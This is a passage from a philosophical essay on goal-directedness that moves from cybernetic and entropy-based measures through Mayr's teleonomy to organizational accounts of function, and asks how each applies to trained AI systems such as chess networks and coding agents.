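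What a machine would do in other circumstances can be explained without mentioning goals. The wiring and the dial determine what a thermostat would do, as the weights do for a frozen network. A dog's nervous system presumably plays the same part. A harder case is a dog that would leave by any exit except one into a hard frost. The dog was trying to get out and also wanted to keep warm, so the case mainly shows that a single conditional is not enough to identify a system's goals. Identifying them means looking for the goals that best account for a wide range of possible behaviour, and some cases may remain unsettled.

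### Plasticity, persistence and directive correlation

Other philosophers described the pattern of behaviour more exactly. The British philosopher Richard Braithwaite emphasised plasticity, a system's ability to reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes. The starting points can differ in their kind of surroundings as well as their location, as when a bird builds a nest in a hedge, under a roof and in an old boot. Persistence is a system's ability to return to its course towards an end after a disturbance, as an ant does when it walks round a stone.

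Gerd Sommerhoff's "directive correlation", from 1950, requires behaviour to match circumstances over a range of cases. When a goalkeeper faces a penalty, the kick determines where the ball will go and also affects, through the goalkeeper's eyes and muscles, where the goalkeeper's hands will go. The dive and the ball's path are directively correlated towards a save if, over some range of possible kicks, each kick would produce a dive that meets that ball. Different kicks must require different dives, so the definition excludes a statue that happens to block one shot and a goalkeeper who always dives left and sometimes makes a save by luck.

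Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, gave a more general definition, which Tugby reconstructs. It applies to a system with parts *A*, *B* and *C* and a possible goal state *G*. The states of the parts together make up the state of the system. Nagel uses "primary variation" for a change in one part that would take the system out of *G* if the other parts stayed as they were. The system is "directively organized" towards *G* if, when such a variation occurs, its parts change so as to keep it in *G* or bring it back. The more primary variations it can compensate for, the more directively organized it is.

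The governor that James Watt invented in 1788 to keep a steam engine at a steady speed fits this definition well. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes how it works. Two metal balls spin round a vertical shaft. If the engine speeds up, perhaps because its load has become lighter, the balls fly further apart. This makes a valve let in less steam, and the engine slows down. If the engine runs too slowly, the balls sink and the valve lets in more steam.

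### The ball in the bowl

A ball in a bowl also fits the definition. It returns to the bottom from any side, which is plasticity, and it still gets there if someone pushes it on the way down, which is persistence. A pendulum does much the same after a gust of wind. Nagel added a condition to exclude both examples. The states of the parts at any one moment must be independent, meaning that no law of nature makes the state of one part fix the state of another.

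The governor passes this test because, if an engineer disconnects it from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of its balls. The ball in the bowl seems to fail because its distance from the bottom fixes the force that pulls it back, so nobody could set the two independently.

The independence condition is weaker than it looks, because whether the ball meets it depends on which variables describe the ball. Its position and velocity at any moment are independent, and so meet the condition, since a person can flick the ball at any speed from any point in the bowl. Two water tanks joined by a pipe are a clearer counterexample. If someone pours water into one tank, water pressure alone makes the levels equal again. If someone closes a tap in the pipe, any level in one tank is compatible with any level in the other, just as with the unhitched governor, so the tanks also meet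 the condition.

The philosopher Mark Bedau argued in 1992 that such physical equilibria are a general problem for cybernetic definitions. These systems recover from disturbance, as the definitions require, but people would not ordinarily say that they have goals. Bedau thought the definitions left out value. A wolf benefits from finding food, but the ball gains nothing by reaching the bottom of the bowl.

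Requiring negative feedback helps only if the requirement covers the mechanism as well as the mathematics. A cup of coffee that starts 8 degrees warmer than the room and loses half the difference every few minutes will be 4 degrees warmer, then 2, then 1. The idealized thermostat produced the same numbers with *k* = 0.5, except that the coffee approaches its "target" from above. The two differ in their parts. Tugby notes that feedback systems have something like a detector and use its readings to adjust their output. The thermostat's sensor is separate from its heater and controls the heater's supply of energy. The coffee, the ball and the tanks have no such part.

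A feedback requirement still counts the cistern of a flush toilet as goal-directed. *The Engineering of Purpose* explains that a float detects the water level and opens or closes a valve, and that the tank refills even after a partial flush. The cistern's goal is derived, since a person sets the water level by adjusting the float. Anyone who thinks a cistern has no goal at all needs a condition beyond feedback. The requirement also excludes behaviour that seems more purposeful than the cistern's, such as the snake's strike.

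Tugby suggests that defenders of the cybernetic view might accept the ball as goal-directed to a low degree. Braithwaite and Nagel already held that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and the ball recovers only from disturbances that leave it inside the bowl. But the range of disturbances a system can recover from is a poor guide to its degree of goal-directedness, because a boulder in a crater a kilometre wide can recover from an enormous number of displacements, while a cheap thermostat may fail in cold weather. If degrees are to help, they should reflect how many kinds of disturbance a system can handle. The boulder can handle only displacement, whereas a wolf hunting a deer can cope with darkness, deep snow and a lame foot.

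### Direction from a surrounding field

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock count the ball as goal-directed and use it as a model for other cases. The shape of the bowl, together with gravity, directs the ball from outside. On their field theory, every goal-directed system is similarly surrounded and guided by a larger structure, which they call a field. For example, a bacterium that swims towards sugar is inside a field of sugar that becomes more concentrated towards the source. If a current carries the bacterium off course, it is usually still inside the field, which guides it back. The theory thus explains plasticity and persistence by the size of the field, because a large field is present at many starting points and remains present after a disturbance.

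Field theory excludes the clock that stops at midnight, because nothing around the clock guides it to that position. It counts the ball, the compass needle and the joined tanks as goal-directed, though perhaps only to a low degree. It also gives a sensible account of a homing torpedo, with the sound of the ship's engines as the field.

Machines that seek or avoid light are harder for field theory to explain. Two of them can move in opposite directions under the same lamp. Since the field is the same for both, the difference between their goals must come from their internal wiring. A field theorist can reply that a field guides only systems able to respond to it. That is true, but it means that the field and the mechanism determine the goal together. The chess network is a similar case. Nothing around the network guides it towards checkmate as the sides of a bowl guide a ball to the bottom,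 and a network with different weights could play to lose from the same position.

### Measuring goals by prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people have good reason to ascribe goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. A system scores high for a goal if assuming that it pursues that goal predicts its behaviour much better than random guessing does.

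Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese to the left or right with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is and moves either towards it or away from it. A utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, expresses the goal under test. Here it gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Find every average level of success that a mouse could achieve, from always missing the cheese to always getting it.
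2. For each level, construct a model mouse that achieves it while otherwise behaving as randomly as possible. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness, and maximising it avoids unnecessary assumptions about the mouse.)
3. Choose the model mouse that best predicts the real one, judging it by the average logarithm of the probability that it gives to the real mouse's moves.
4. Subtract the score of a model that guesses at random.

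If the real mouse moves towards the cheese with probability *p*, whichever side the cheese is on, the result for this example simplifies to:

*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2

| Probability of moving towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.69 |

The measure allows for failure because the model mice include poor performers, so a mouse that often misses the cheese can still score above zero. Including them also means, oddly, that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that neither pattern is likely to be an accident, and they note that a minus sign could mark the difference. A system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect.

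MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes pushed the agent towards it. The more often an agent acted at random, the lower its score. Scores for the stated goal also fell when the researchers enlarged the goal area from one square to as many as four, even though the agents still acted optimally. Many policies would reach an easy goal anyway, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it.

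Suppose someone pushes the ball in the bowl up the left or the right side with equal probability, and the bottom of the bowl takes the place of the cheese. The ball always rolls towards the bottom, so it scores 0.69 on this test, the same as a perfect mouse. But the measure compares the goal only with random guessing, and nobody thinks that balls roll at random. A better comparison would be with the law of motion, which is short and predicts the ball's path perfectly without mentioning a goal. For a chess network, the corresponding description is a list of perhaps millions of weights, and "it will play moves that lead to a win" is a far shorter guide to what it does. An earlier method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which MacDermott and colleagues discuss, comes closer to this comparison because it estimates the probability that a system is an agent and not just a device.

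The measure does not solve the problem of multiple goals either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a final outcome only through some intermediate outcome, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. In training, the chess network could get the scoring program to record a win only by winning on the board, so it must score at least as high for winning as for causing the record. If the network never makes a mistake, the two scores are equal, and the measure gives no reason to attribute one goal rather than the other.

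The score also depends heavily on which variables an observer chooses. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score when the chosen variables are its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model against the text it produces would not be very informative. A system may also score low because its real goal involves something that nobody thought to measure. An outsider cannot calculate the score from recordings of behaviour alone, because the method involves running different policies in the system's environment.

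### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They use the example of a mouse and some cheese. If the cheese is removed, no way of moving is better than any other, so random wandering and a determined search both score zero. In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so a mouse that wants to reach the black hole cannot show it by how it moves.

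Removing the cheese recreates the problem of Scheffler's empty mousehole, and the same remedy applies. An experimenter can put cheese in the grid and see what the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard point to a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that first estimates what a system can do and then measures how fully it uses that ability for a given task. The method could distinguish a mouse that does not want the cheese from one that cannot reach it.

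Their argument about detail is stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and it is unclear whether it would still go for the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. An experimenter can rule out some answers by substitution. If the mouse runs just as eagerly to a yellow block of wood, then cheese as such was not guiding it. But each experiment can separate only goals that would lead to different behaviour in that experiment, and someone can always think of a finer distinction. Goals will therefore remain somewhat indefinite, as they often are for people. Some answers are still better than others. If a mouse ignores granite and crosses a maze for cheese, we can reject granite as its goal.

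Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical obstacle to scoring AI agents that work among people and other agents, but a score can have a definite value even when it is hard to calculate.

Rajcic and Søgaard are equally sceptical about looking for goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the weights do not directly encode goals. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that these classifiers could not identify the task from the weights. Each network had still learned one of the two tasks,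 and running it would show which.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had more success with a network's internal activity. They trained versions of a language model on mathematics problems, giving some versions feedback on every piece of the text and others on only one randomly chosen piece. A classifier learned to tell the versions apart, and could still do so for models trained on a different set of problems. Xu and Rivera treat sparse feedback as a stand-in for goal-directedness because an agent rewarded in only a few situations has to plan further ahead. But the classifier may only be detecting how the models were trained, and the experiment does not show that the models with sparse feedback had goals that the others lacked.

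The ball's high score gives Rajcic and Søgaard some support, since it depended on someone choosing to treat the direction of rolling as a decision. But speed also depends on a choice of reference frame, because a passenger can be at rest relative to a train and moving relative to the ground. Once the frame is chosen, the speed is not a matter of opinion. Likewise, once the variables, the utility function and the environment are fixed, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 whoever does the calculation.

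Observers still have to choose a model, but evidence partly constrains their choice. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal should keep predicting behaviour when circumstances change, whereas a spurious one may fit only the situations already examined. The system's mechanism provides further evidence, which does not depend on who is looking. A cistern contains a float that detects the water level and controls the valve, whereas a ball in a bowl contains nothing that detects the bottom.

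## Teleonomy: goal-directedness as the running of a program

A biologist can report that a turtle went ashore to lay her eggs or, more cautiously, that she went ashore and laid her eggs. Nahas points out that the cautious version leaves out why she went. Mid-twentieth-century biologists wanted to keep asking such questions, but the word "teleology" suggested vital forces or causes in the future. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed calling end-directed systems "teleonomic", so that biologists could describe something as directed to an end without implying that the end had caused it.

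Pittendrigh thought such descriptions had become respectable because biologists no longer saw evolution as progress towards perfection, they understood natural selection better, and engineers were building end-seeking machines. Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, traces the word to an earlier use by the psychologist Floyd Allport, who in 1937 wanted to describe people by what they seem to be trying to do, without attributing hidden traits to them that make them do it.

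Pittendrigh tied teleonomy closely to adaptation. He held that organization always exists relative to some end, and that in living things organization and adaptation are nearly the same. An observer could recognise an adaptation just by watching the animal, but only natural selection could explain where the organization came from. In 1966 the evolutionary biologist George C. Williams used "teleonomy" to name the study of adaptation.

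Ernst Mayr, a founder of modern evolutionary theory, narrowed the word's meaning in 1961 to cover only systems that operate on the basis of a program. In 1974 he applied it to processes and behaviour instead of systems, because a torpedo in storage is not pursuing anything. Okasha (2022) agrees with this restriction in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. We can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

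### Mayr's definitions

Junger (1993), in *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr*, reproduces part of the 1974 essay as Mayr revised it for a book in 1988. Mayr there divides the processes that reach an end into two kinds:

- A teleomatic process reaches its end state through natural law alone. A stone dropped into a well comes to rest at the bottom, and a piece of red-hot iron cools to the temperature of its surroundings. Such a process stops when its potential runs out or something blocks it.
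- A teleonomic process "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". Mayr's examples include migration, courtship, feeding and the growth of an embryo.

Mayr can exclude the ball in the bowl and the cooling coffee without Nagel's independence condition, because both are teleomatic. The distinction depends entirely on what a program is. *The Teleological Program* (Vitale, 2021) quotes Mayr's tentative 1974 definition of a program as "coded or prearranged information" that controls a process and leads it towards a given end. Mayr added that a program is material and exists before the process begins. By 1992 he was also writing that it contains a "blueprint of the goal" and instructions for using the blueprint.

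These conditions resolve the old worry about backward causes. On Mayr's account, the program that guides a salmon to the stream where it hatched existed before the salmon set out. The account also allows for missing goals, since a salmon can be heading for a stream that has dried up, just as the cat can wait at an empty mousehole.

Mayr distinguished closed programs from open ones. A closed program has complete instructions in the DNA, and he thought that most instinctive behaviour in insects was of this sort. An open program can take in further information during the animal's life, through learning or other experience. Mayr illustrated the contrast with two birds. A young cowbird grows up in the nest of another species and never sees another cowbird there, yet it seeks out cowbirds as soon as it is independent. A newly hatched goose inherits a readiness to follow something, but experience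 determines what it follows, because it will accept the first moving object it can follow as its parent.

### Why Mayr put the program before feedback

Mayr admired "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" but thought its emphasis on negative feedback was a mistake. He argued that feedback makes the pursuit of a goal more precise but neither sets the goal nor starts the pursuit. The person who sets the thermostat determines the temperature of the house, and the naval officer who fires the torpedo determines which ship it will chase. He gave this role in organisms to the program. Mayr was asking where the target *r* in the simple loop described earlier comes from, whereas feedback acts on the error once there is a target.

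This is a fair point about feedback, but Mayr's examples do not help his own theory much. The householder and the officer are outside the machines they direct, so at most the examples show that the goals of thermostats and torpedoes are derived from the people who set them. Mayr needed something inside the organism that could do what the officer does without needing someone to direct it in turn, and he believed that molecular biology had found it in DNA.

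The program account handles behaviour that involves no correction better than the feedback account does. For example, a program could have aimed the snake's strike. Prearranged information that leads towards a repair is also at least the right kind of thing to explain why Codex's repairs were so well aimed even without tests.

### Does the program's origin matter?

If something counts as a program only because selection produced it, teleonomy is a history-based account in the language of computing. The 1974 essay suggests this when it says that each program is the result of natural selection. But it also calls the origin of the program "an entirely independent matter", in a passage that Nahas quotes, and warns against combining present functioning and past history in one explanation.

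The two statements are compatible if the first describes the programs that happen to exist and the second concerns the definition. Every diamond once came out of the ground, but that was never part of what made it a diamond, as laboratory-grown diamonds later showed. Mayr settled the question in his 1988 revision. The philosopher David Hull had called his definition historical, and Mayr replied that this was misleading. A program might come from gradual selection, learning or one lucky large mutation, but its origin was "quite immaterial" to whether a process counted as teleonomic.

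Mayr's definition and selected-effects accounts disagree about lucky mutations. If a mutation that neither parent carried makes a bird the first of its kind to fly south in autumn, the flight is already goal-directed on Mayr's definition, but it has no function yet on a selected-effects account, since no earlier bird survived by doing the same. They also disagree about Millikan's accidental double. Millikan thinks it would only resemble a creature with goals, but on Mayr's definition it would have them, because its cells would contain the same DNA as anyone else's.

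Mayr's teleonomy is therefore an alternative to historical accounts of goals, while Pittendrigh's is closer to a historical account, even though he thought that observers could recognise adaptations without knowing their past. Late in life, Pittendrigh compared the genome to a computer program and wrote that "Darwin's Demon was the programmer". Mayr had resisted this way of thinking. He feared that explaining organisms' goals by their evolution would make evolution itself look purposeful, and he insisted that natural selection favours present success and never sets future goals.

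The two approaches can also attribute different goals to the same ordinary animal. Okasha discusses Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. Experiments with artificial lights indicate that the movement keeps the light around them roughly constant. Selection probably favoured the movement because of something that goes along with the light level, such as avoiding predators. The plankton's program therefore steers by light, even though the behaviour was probably selected for safety. Training could easily produce an AI system that likewise steers by something that merely accompanied a high score.

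### Circularity, loaded dice and genes

Hennig observes that Mayr says little about programs in his definition except that they give teleonomic processes their direction. Hennig thinks this vagueness may be a virtue, but it invites the objection that Mayr has only moved the difficulty from the word "teleological" to the word "program". Mayr anticipated this objection and answered that a program, however defined, is a material thing that exists beforehand, so citing it gives a causal explanation. This answer avoids backward causation but does not remove the circularity. A frog's DNA helps to produce an adult frog, but also waste and eventually a corpse. To call the adult frog the end for which the DNA contains instructions, Mayr needs a way to distinguish that result from the others. He could appeal to selection, but that would make goals depend on history again. A theory of representation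 might also work, but he did not have one.

Hennig himself objects that Mayr built an explanation into the definition of teleonomy. If teleonomic processes are by definition those that owe their direction to a program, nobody can discover that migration is teleonomic but works in some other way. This objection seems less serious. Biologists who found that migration works without a program could conclude that it is goal-directed but not teleonomic, though they would then need another account of goal-directedness.

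Mayr did not want to separate organisms from machines, and in 1974 he suggested that the simplest program might be the weight inside a loaded die. But a loaded die comes up six because of gravity, just as a stone falls to the bottom of a well. If prearrangement is enough to make the weight a program, then someone who places a stone at the top of a slope has programmed it to roll down. The roulette wheel that Taylor used against Rosenblueth and colleagues would also count as goal-directed again.

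Mayr retreated in 1992, writing that human artefacts are only analogous to teleonomic things. Vitale finds this close to paradoxical, because Mayr had borrowed the idea of a program from computers and was still using computers to explain it. A better repair would have been to define "program" more strictly, so that a lump of lead doesn't count as one. For example, the definition might require separate instructions that something else reads and carries out.

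Ernest Nagel thought the definition was too broad even for organisms. He argued that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed, but hardly anyone would call it goal-directed. He also objected that we cannot see an animal's program, so our judgement that the animal has a goal must rest on something else. Okasha rightly rejects this second argument because it confuses how we find out that a process is goal-directed with what makes it goal-directed.

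The biological evidence has gone against Mayr's view that genes contain a program. Okasha describes the genome as highly reactive. Which genes are active, and when, often depends on triggers in the environment, and this fits badly with a fixed set of instructions that starts and directs the process. Nahas adds a criticism from Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian and philosopher of science, who noticed that talk of genetic programs treats genes as both the switches and the things switched. DNA might instead be a store of information that the whole cell uses. Even François Jacob, who helped to make the genetic program famous, called it a model borrowed from computers and listed ways the two differ.

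### Fact, bias or heuristic?

If there is no program, it is less clear what makes it true that a salmon is trying to reach its stream. Okasha considers three readings of such statements. They might be literally true, they might express an anthropomorphic bias (a habit of seeing human purposes where there are none), or they might be a heuristic, strictly false but useful for investigating what animals do. For example, evolutionary biologists sometimes explain why female rats kill malformed offspring by saying that the mothers know the young will not survive and do not want to waste resources on them. Someone could find this explanation helpful without believing it.

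Okasha gives three reasons to doubt the literal reading. First, biologists rarely use "goal-directed" as a technical term, but they routinely refer to functions. Second, the processes that supposedly have goals vary widely, and learning how a salamander regrows a leg reveals nothing about how a salmon finds its stream. Third, psychological studies suggest that people tend from an early age to see purposes where none exist, and scientists may share this tendency.

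The second reason proves less than it seems to, because processes with different machinery can share a form of control. A steam governor and a thermostat have almost no parts in common, and knowing how one is built would not enable anyone to build the other, but both really work by negative feedback. The psychological evidence shows why we should not trust our first impressions of purpose, but it does not show that they are always wrong. The literal reading needs some feature that the cases share and that does not depend on our reactions to them.

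Okasha thinks this feature would have to be inside the system, because outward behaviour is compatible with too many goals. His preferred candidate is an inner state that represents the goal, consciously or not, and helps bring it about. This keeps the attractive part of Mayr's account, a present internal cause, and drops the doubtful claim about genes. Okasha admits that his proposal may not cover everything biologists have called goal-directed. It would cover a tadpole's growth into a frog only if something in the tadpole's genome represented the frog, which is controversial.

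### What is the program in a trained AI system?

A trained AI system involves several things that could be called its program, and they do not all specify the same end, so it is not obvious that the system satisfies Mayr's definition just because it runs on a computer. This section uses his 1974 definition because the later restriction to living things would exclude AI systems by definition. Under the 1974 definition, a program must be material, exist before the behaviour begins, control the behaviour, and contain information that leads it to a particular end.

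| Candidate | Controls behaviour during use? | Specifies an end? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Usually not | Yes, explicitly |
| Training code | No | Yes, through the reward function |
| Weights | Yes | Perhaps, but not in a form anyone can simply read |
| Instructions in the prompt | Yes, if the network follows them | Often, in plain words |

The reward function is the rule that scores a system's outputs during training. For the chess network, it might give 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It is the clearest specification of a goal in the network's history, but it is not the finished network's program, because a deployed network usually contains no copy of it. The developers could delete the reward function after training and the network would still play the same moves.

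Training, however, is itself a process that fits Mayr's definition fairly well. The training code exists before the run, controls it and directs it towards higher scores. Training therefore has a goal in Mayr's sense, whereas he denied that natural selection does. But the goal belongs to the training run, and nothing in his definition implies that the resulting network has it too.

In some systems, a scoring rule is part of the running program. A traditional chess program looks several moves ahead and gives checkmate the highest score, and an agent may draft several answers and submit the one that a separate model scores highest. A network may also have learned to estimate its chances of winning. This estimate could serve as an internal guide to winning, though an estimate learned from results is not a copy of the rule that scored them.

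The weights meet most of Mayr's criteria. They are physically stored, they exist before the game, and together with the software that runs them they determine how likely each move is. The biologist Max Delbrück described DNA as an "unmoved mover" that acts and creates form without being changed, and this description fits the weights of a frozen policy better than it fits a genome.

Whether the weights specify an end depends on what counts as specifying one. They meet the standard of the loaded die, because they make winning likely just as the lead makes a six likely. The 1992 standard requires both instructions and a blueprint of the goal, and the chess network might not have a blueprint. It might contain only an enormous stock of good responses to positions, with no separate part that represents winning.

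Okasha describes a test from animal psychology, due to Anthony Dickinson, for telling goal-directed action from habit. A rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then makes the reward unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing is a habit. The chess network receives only positions, so its input cannot include the information that winning has lost its value. Unless it is retrained, it will keep making the winning moves, much as the rat with a habit keeps pressing. This leaves less reason to assume that the network represents winning, though it does not prove that the network lacks such a representation.

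Evidence from inside a network can be more informative than its behaviour. Wang-Lin and colleagues' bug-hunting model had an inner state that registered supposed bugs and drove its edits, which is part of what Okasha's proposal requires. Mayr held that biologists infer an organism's program from its behaviour. If behaviour were also the only way to find out what a network's weights specify, the program account could not distinguish the goal of winning from the goal of getting a win recorded.

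Prompts are much easier to read. When a user asks a coding agent to make the failing tests pass, the request exists before the run and states an end in ordinary language. It also starts the run, since a network computes nothing until it receives an input, and Mayr wanted the program to initiate behaviour. But the same words typed into the chess network would do nothing, and a language model might ignore them. Since Mayr's definition requires control, a prompt belongs to the program only as far as changing it would change what the agent does. Codex almost always followed the ban on running tests, so that instruction counts as part of its program.

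A language model with its prompt looks like an open program. The weights supply a general readiness to pursue whatever goal is in the prompt, and the prompt supplies the particular goal, as the first moving object does for the goose. Unlike the goose, the model does not retain that goal after the run. The chess network, which takes no instructions, is closer to an insect with a closed program.

On this reading, the user who writes the prompt corresponds to Mayr's naval officer, and the goal of the run is at least partly derived. The run still meets the definition, which depends on what controls the process and not on who put it there. The definition does not require training either. If a set of weights identical to the agent's came about by chance and received the same request, it would be running the same program and would have the same goal.

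## Goals that come from self-maintenance

Organizational accounts hold that a system has goals of its own if its activity helps maintain the conditions it needs to continue existing. They start from a difference between organisms and artifacts. A wolf that stops eating soon dies, and nobody sets its targets the way a householder sets a thermostat's target or a user sets most of a coding agent's targets in a given run.

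The philosopher Hans Jonas made a related criticism of cybernetics in 1953. According to *Organisational teleology 2.0* (Bich, 2024), Jonas thought that cyberneticians had missed the difference between serving a purpose and having one. A feedback mechanism by itself only serves a purpose, and something else has to make and repair it. By contrast, the mechanism that regulates an animal's temperature helps keep alive the body that built it.

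### The candle flame and the cell

A candle flame is a simple case of self-maintenance. According to Mossio and colleagues, the flame's heat vaporizes wax and keeps the temperature high enough for the vapour to burn. It also creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries away waste gases. The flame therefore helps maintain the conditions it depends on, and this circular dependence is a minimal form of organizational closure. "Closure" means that the flame would go out if its own activity stopped having these effects, although it still needs a supply of wax and air.

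A rock lasts much longer than a flame but does not maintain itself. Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, point out that bonds between a rock's molecules hold it together and remain in place long after the magma it formed from has cooled. A damaged rock does not repair itself, and splitting it produces two smaller rocks. A living cell has to take in energy and use it to repair itself. Cutting a cell in two at an arbitrary point usually stops the processes that hold it together, and it falls apart.

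Organizational accounts can exclude the ball in the bowl because it is like the rock. It rolls to the bottom, but it would be the same ball if it stayed on the rim. For Mossio and colleagues, a self-maintaining system's goal states are the states in which it can exist, not just any states it returns to.

Closure alone does not give a system functional parts. Mossio and colleagues deny that the parts of a flame have functions, even though it contains many kinds of molecule. These molecules all contribute to a single pattern, the flame, which melts the wax and draws in the air as a whole. The wick has a distinct job, but the flame did not make it. A cell, however, makes separate structures that do different things for it, a feature Mossio and colleagues call organizational differentiation. Its membrane keeps the chemicals inside at suitable concentrations, and its DNA serves as a template for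 proteins, which decay quickly and need constant replacement.

They illustrate the transition with an imaginary chemical system. At first it contains only one kind of molecule, which speeds up its own production. The system maintains itself, but it makes no sense to ask what one molecule is for as opposed to another. Then some of the molecules start producing a second kind, which forms a membrane and keeps the raw materials from drifting away. The two kinds now contribute to the system's maintenance in different ways, so each can have a function.

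### Three conditions for a function

Mossio and colleagues combine closure and differentiation in a definition. A trait T has a function in a system S with organization O if and only if:

- C1. T contributes to maintaining O;
- C2. O exerts some of the constraints under which T is produced and maintained; and
- C3. S is organizationally differentiated.

The heart meets all three conditions. It helps maintain the body by pumping blood, which carries nutrients to the cells, removes waste and helps keep temperature and acidity stable (C1). The body builds the heart and keeps it alive (C2). The body also produces many other structures that help maintain it in different ways (C3).

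As in Wright's definition, the heart is there because it pumps blood. But the "because" now refers to a loop in the living body rather than to the hearts of its ancestors. If the heart stopped pumping, the body would die and the heart with it. The leak in Boorse's hose does not qualify, because the hose is not a differentiated system that makes and maintains its own leak.

Oxygen meets C1 and C3 but not C2, because the body needs oxygen but does not produce it. Mossio and colleagues therefore call oxygen useful but not functional. The sound of the heartbeat is a harder case, which defenders of selected effects had used to argue that only history separates functions from lucky benefits. Mossio and colleagues reply by distinguishing "regimes of self-maintenance", the different ways a system of a given kind can be organized and still survive. A trait's primary function is what it contributes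 in the most basic regime that produces and maintains it, which for the heart is pumping. The sound may have a secondary function in a more complex regime that includes doctors and hospitals, much as a nose warms air in the basic regime and may also hold up glasses.

This reply shows that a present feature can rank a part's effects, but the result does not exactly match the historical verdict. A selected-effects account gives the sound no function, whereas this reply allows that it may have a minor one. The ranking also depends on which regime counts as basic, and Mossio and colleagues accept that this varies with the context in which someone defines the kind of system.

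### From "it would cease to exist" to "it is supposed to"

To say that a heart is for pumping is to say that it is supposed to pump. Mossio and colleagues claim that closure explains this standard as well as the heart's presence. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A self-maintaining system exists only as long as its activity has certain effects.
2. Its existence therefore depends on what it does.
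3. What it does is therefore relevant to the system itself, and not just to an observer.
4. If an effect is relevant to a system in this way, the system is supposed to produce it.
5. The system is therefore supposed to produce the effects that keep it in existence.

The first two steps are true of both flames and wolves. The step from there to "supposed to" is doubtful, because "must" can mean either that something is necessary for an outcome or that it ought to happen. A hurricane must stay over warm water if it is to keep going, but nobody thinks it does something wrong when it reaches land and dies out. "People must stop eating if they are to starve" also has the same form as "people must eat if they are to live", so the necessity alone cannot show why living, rather than starving, sets the standard.

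Closure gives survival a special place in explanation, but that doesn't make survival valuable. Eating keeps a person alive, and being alive makes further eating possible, so the effects of eating help to explain why the person is still there and still eats. Starving does not sustain itself in this way. The third step is to infer, from the fact that a system's existence depends on an effect, that the effect is relevant to the system in a sense strong enough to support a norm. A flame depends on its heat, but it is hard to see how the heat could matter to the flame. Mossio and colleagues cannot set this case aside, because they hold that closure is enough to ground norms and that flames have closure.

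The argument is more convincing if "supposed to" only marks a standard of success and failure. Christensen and Bickhard identify norms with limits on the behaviour of a system's parts, within which the organization survives and beyond which it breaks down. Whether a heart is within its limits is then a matter of fact that affects what happens next. This allows for failure, as any account of goals must. It does not show that survival is good for the system, which is the element Bedau thought cybernetic definitions left out. Historical accounts have no advantage here. It is a fact that ancestral hearts survived because they pumped, but someone who doubts that present needs can create a norm may equally doubt that past successes can.

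### From the functions of parts to the goals of wholes

The definition of a function concerns parts, such as hearts and membranes. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?*, extended the account to whole organisms. They argue that a living organization is teleological because it determines itself, meaning that its activity helps to determine its own conditions of existence. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* notes that supporters of this approach often cite Immanuel Kant, who in 1790 described a natural purpose as an "organised and self-organising being".

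Mossio and Bich use a more exact version of closure, "closure of constraints". A constraint is a structure that channels a process and stays unchanged during it. A pipe channels water, and an enzyme makes a reaction possible without being used up. In a cell, enzymes help to make the membrane, and the membrane keeps in the materials from which the cell makes more enzymes. A set of constraints has closure if each depends on another in the set for its production or maintenance, and helps to produce or maintain another. According to Bich, the goal of the whole system is to maintain the conditions of its existence that its own organization influences. A plant needs the sun to keep shining, but this is not one of its goals, because the plant's organization has no influence on the sun. On this account, functions depend on goals, as Tugby also held. The heart's function, for example, is to contribute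 to the goal of the whole body.

Bich came to think that this theory was too permissive, because it left open whether whirlpools and other self-organizing physical patterns have goals. Bich also came to think it was too thin, because it described a system that keeps producing its parts but never has to choose between different ways of staying alive. A real cell could not stay alive by running every process all the time, so it constantly adjusts what it does. It produces ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for many of its reactions, when ATP levels are low, and it makes particular proteins when it needs them.

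Bich therefore adds regulatory control, which allows an organism to actively pursue the goal that closure gives it. Besides the constraints that produce and maintain the cell's parts, there must be others that respond to conditions inside or outside the cell and adjust the first kind. For example, an enzyme called a kinase can switch other enzymes on or off in response to a signalling molecule. Bich says that organisms "make decisions" in this way, but this need only mean that they change what they do according to their circumstances.

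| | Maintains itself | Makes parts with different jobs | Regulates its activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes |
| Candle flame | Yes | No | No |
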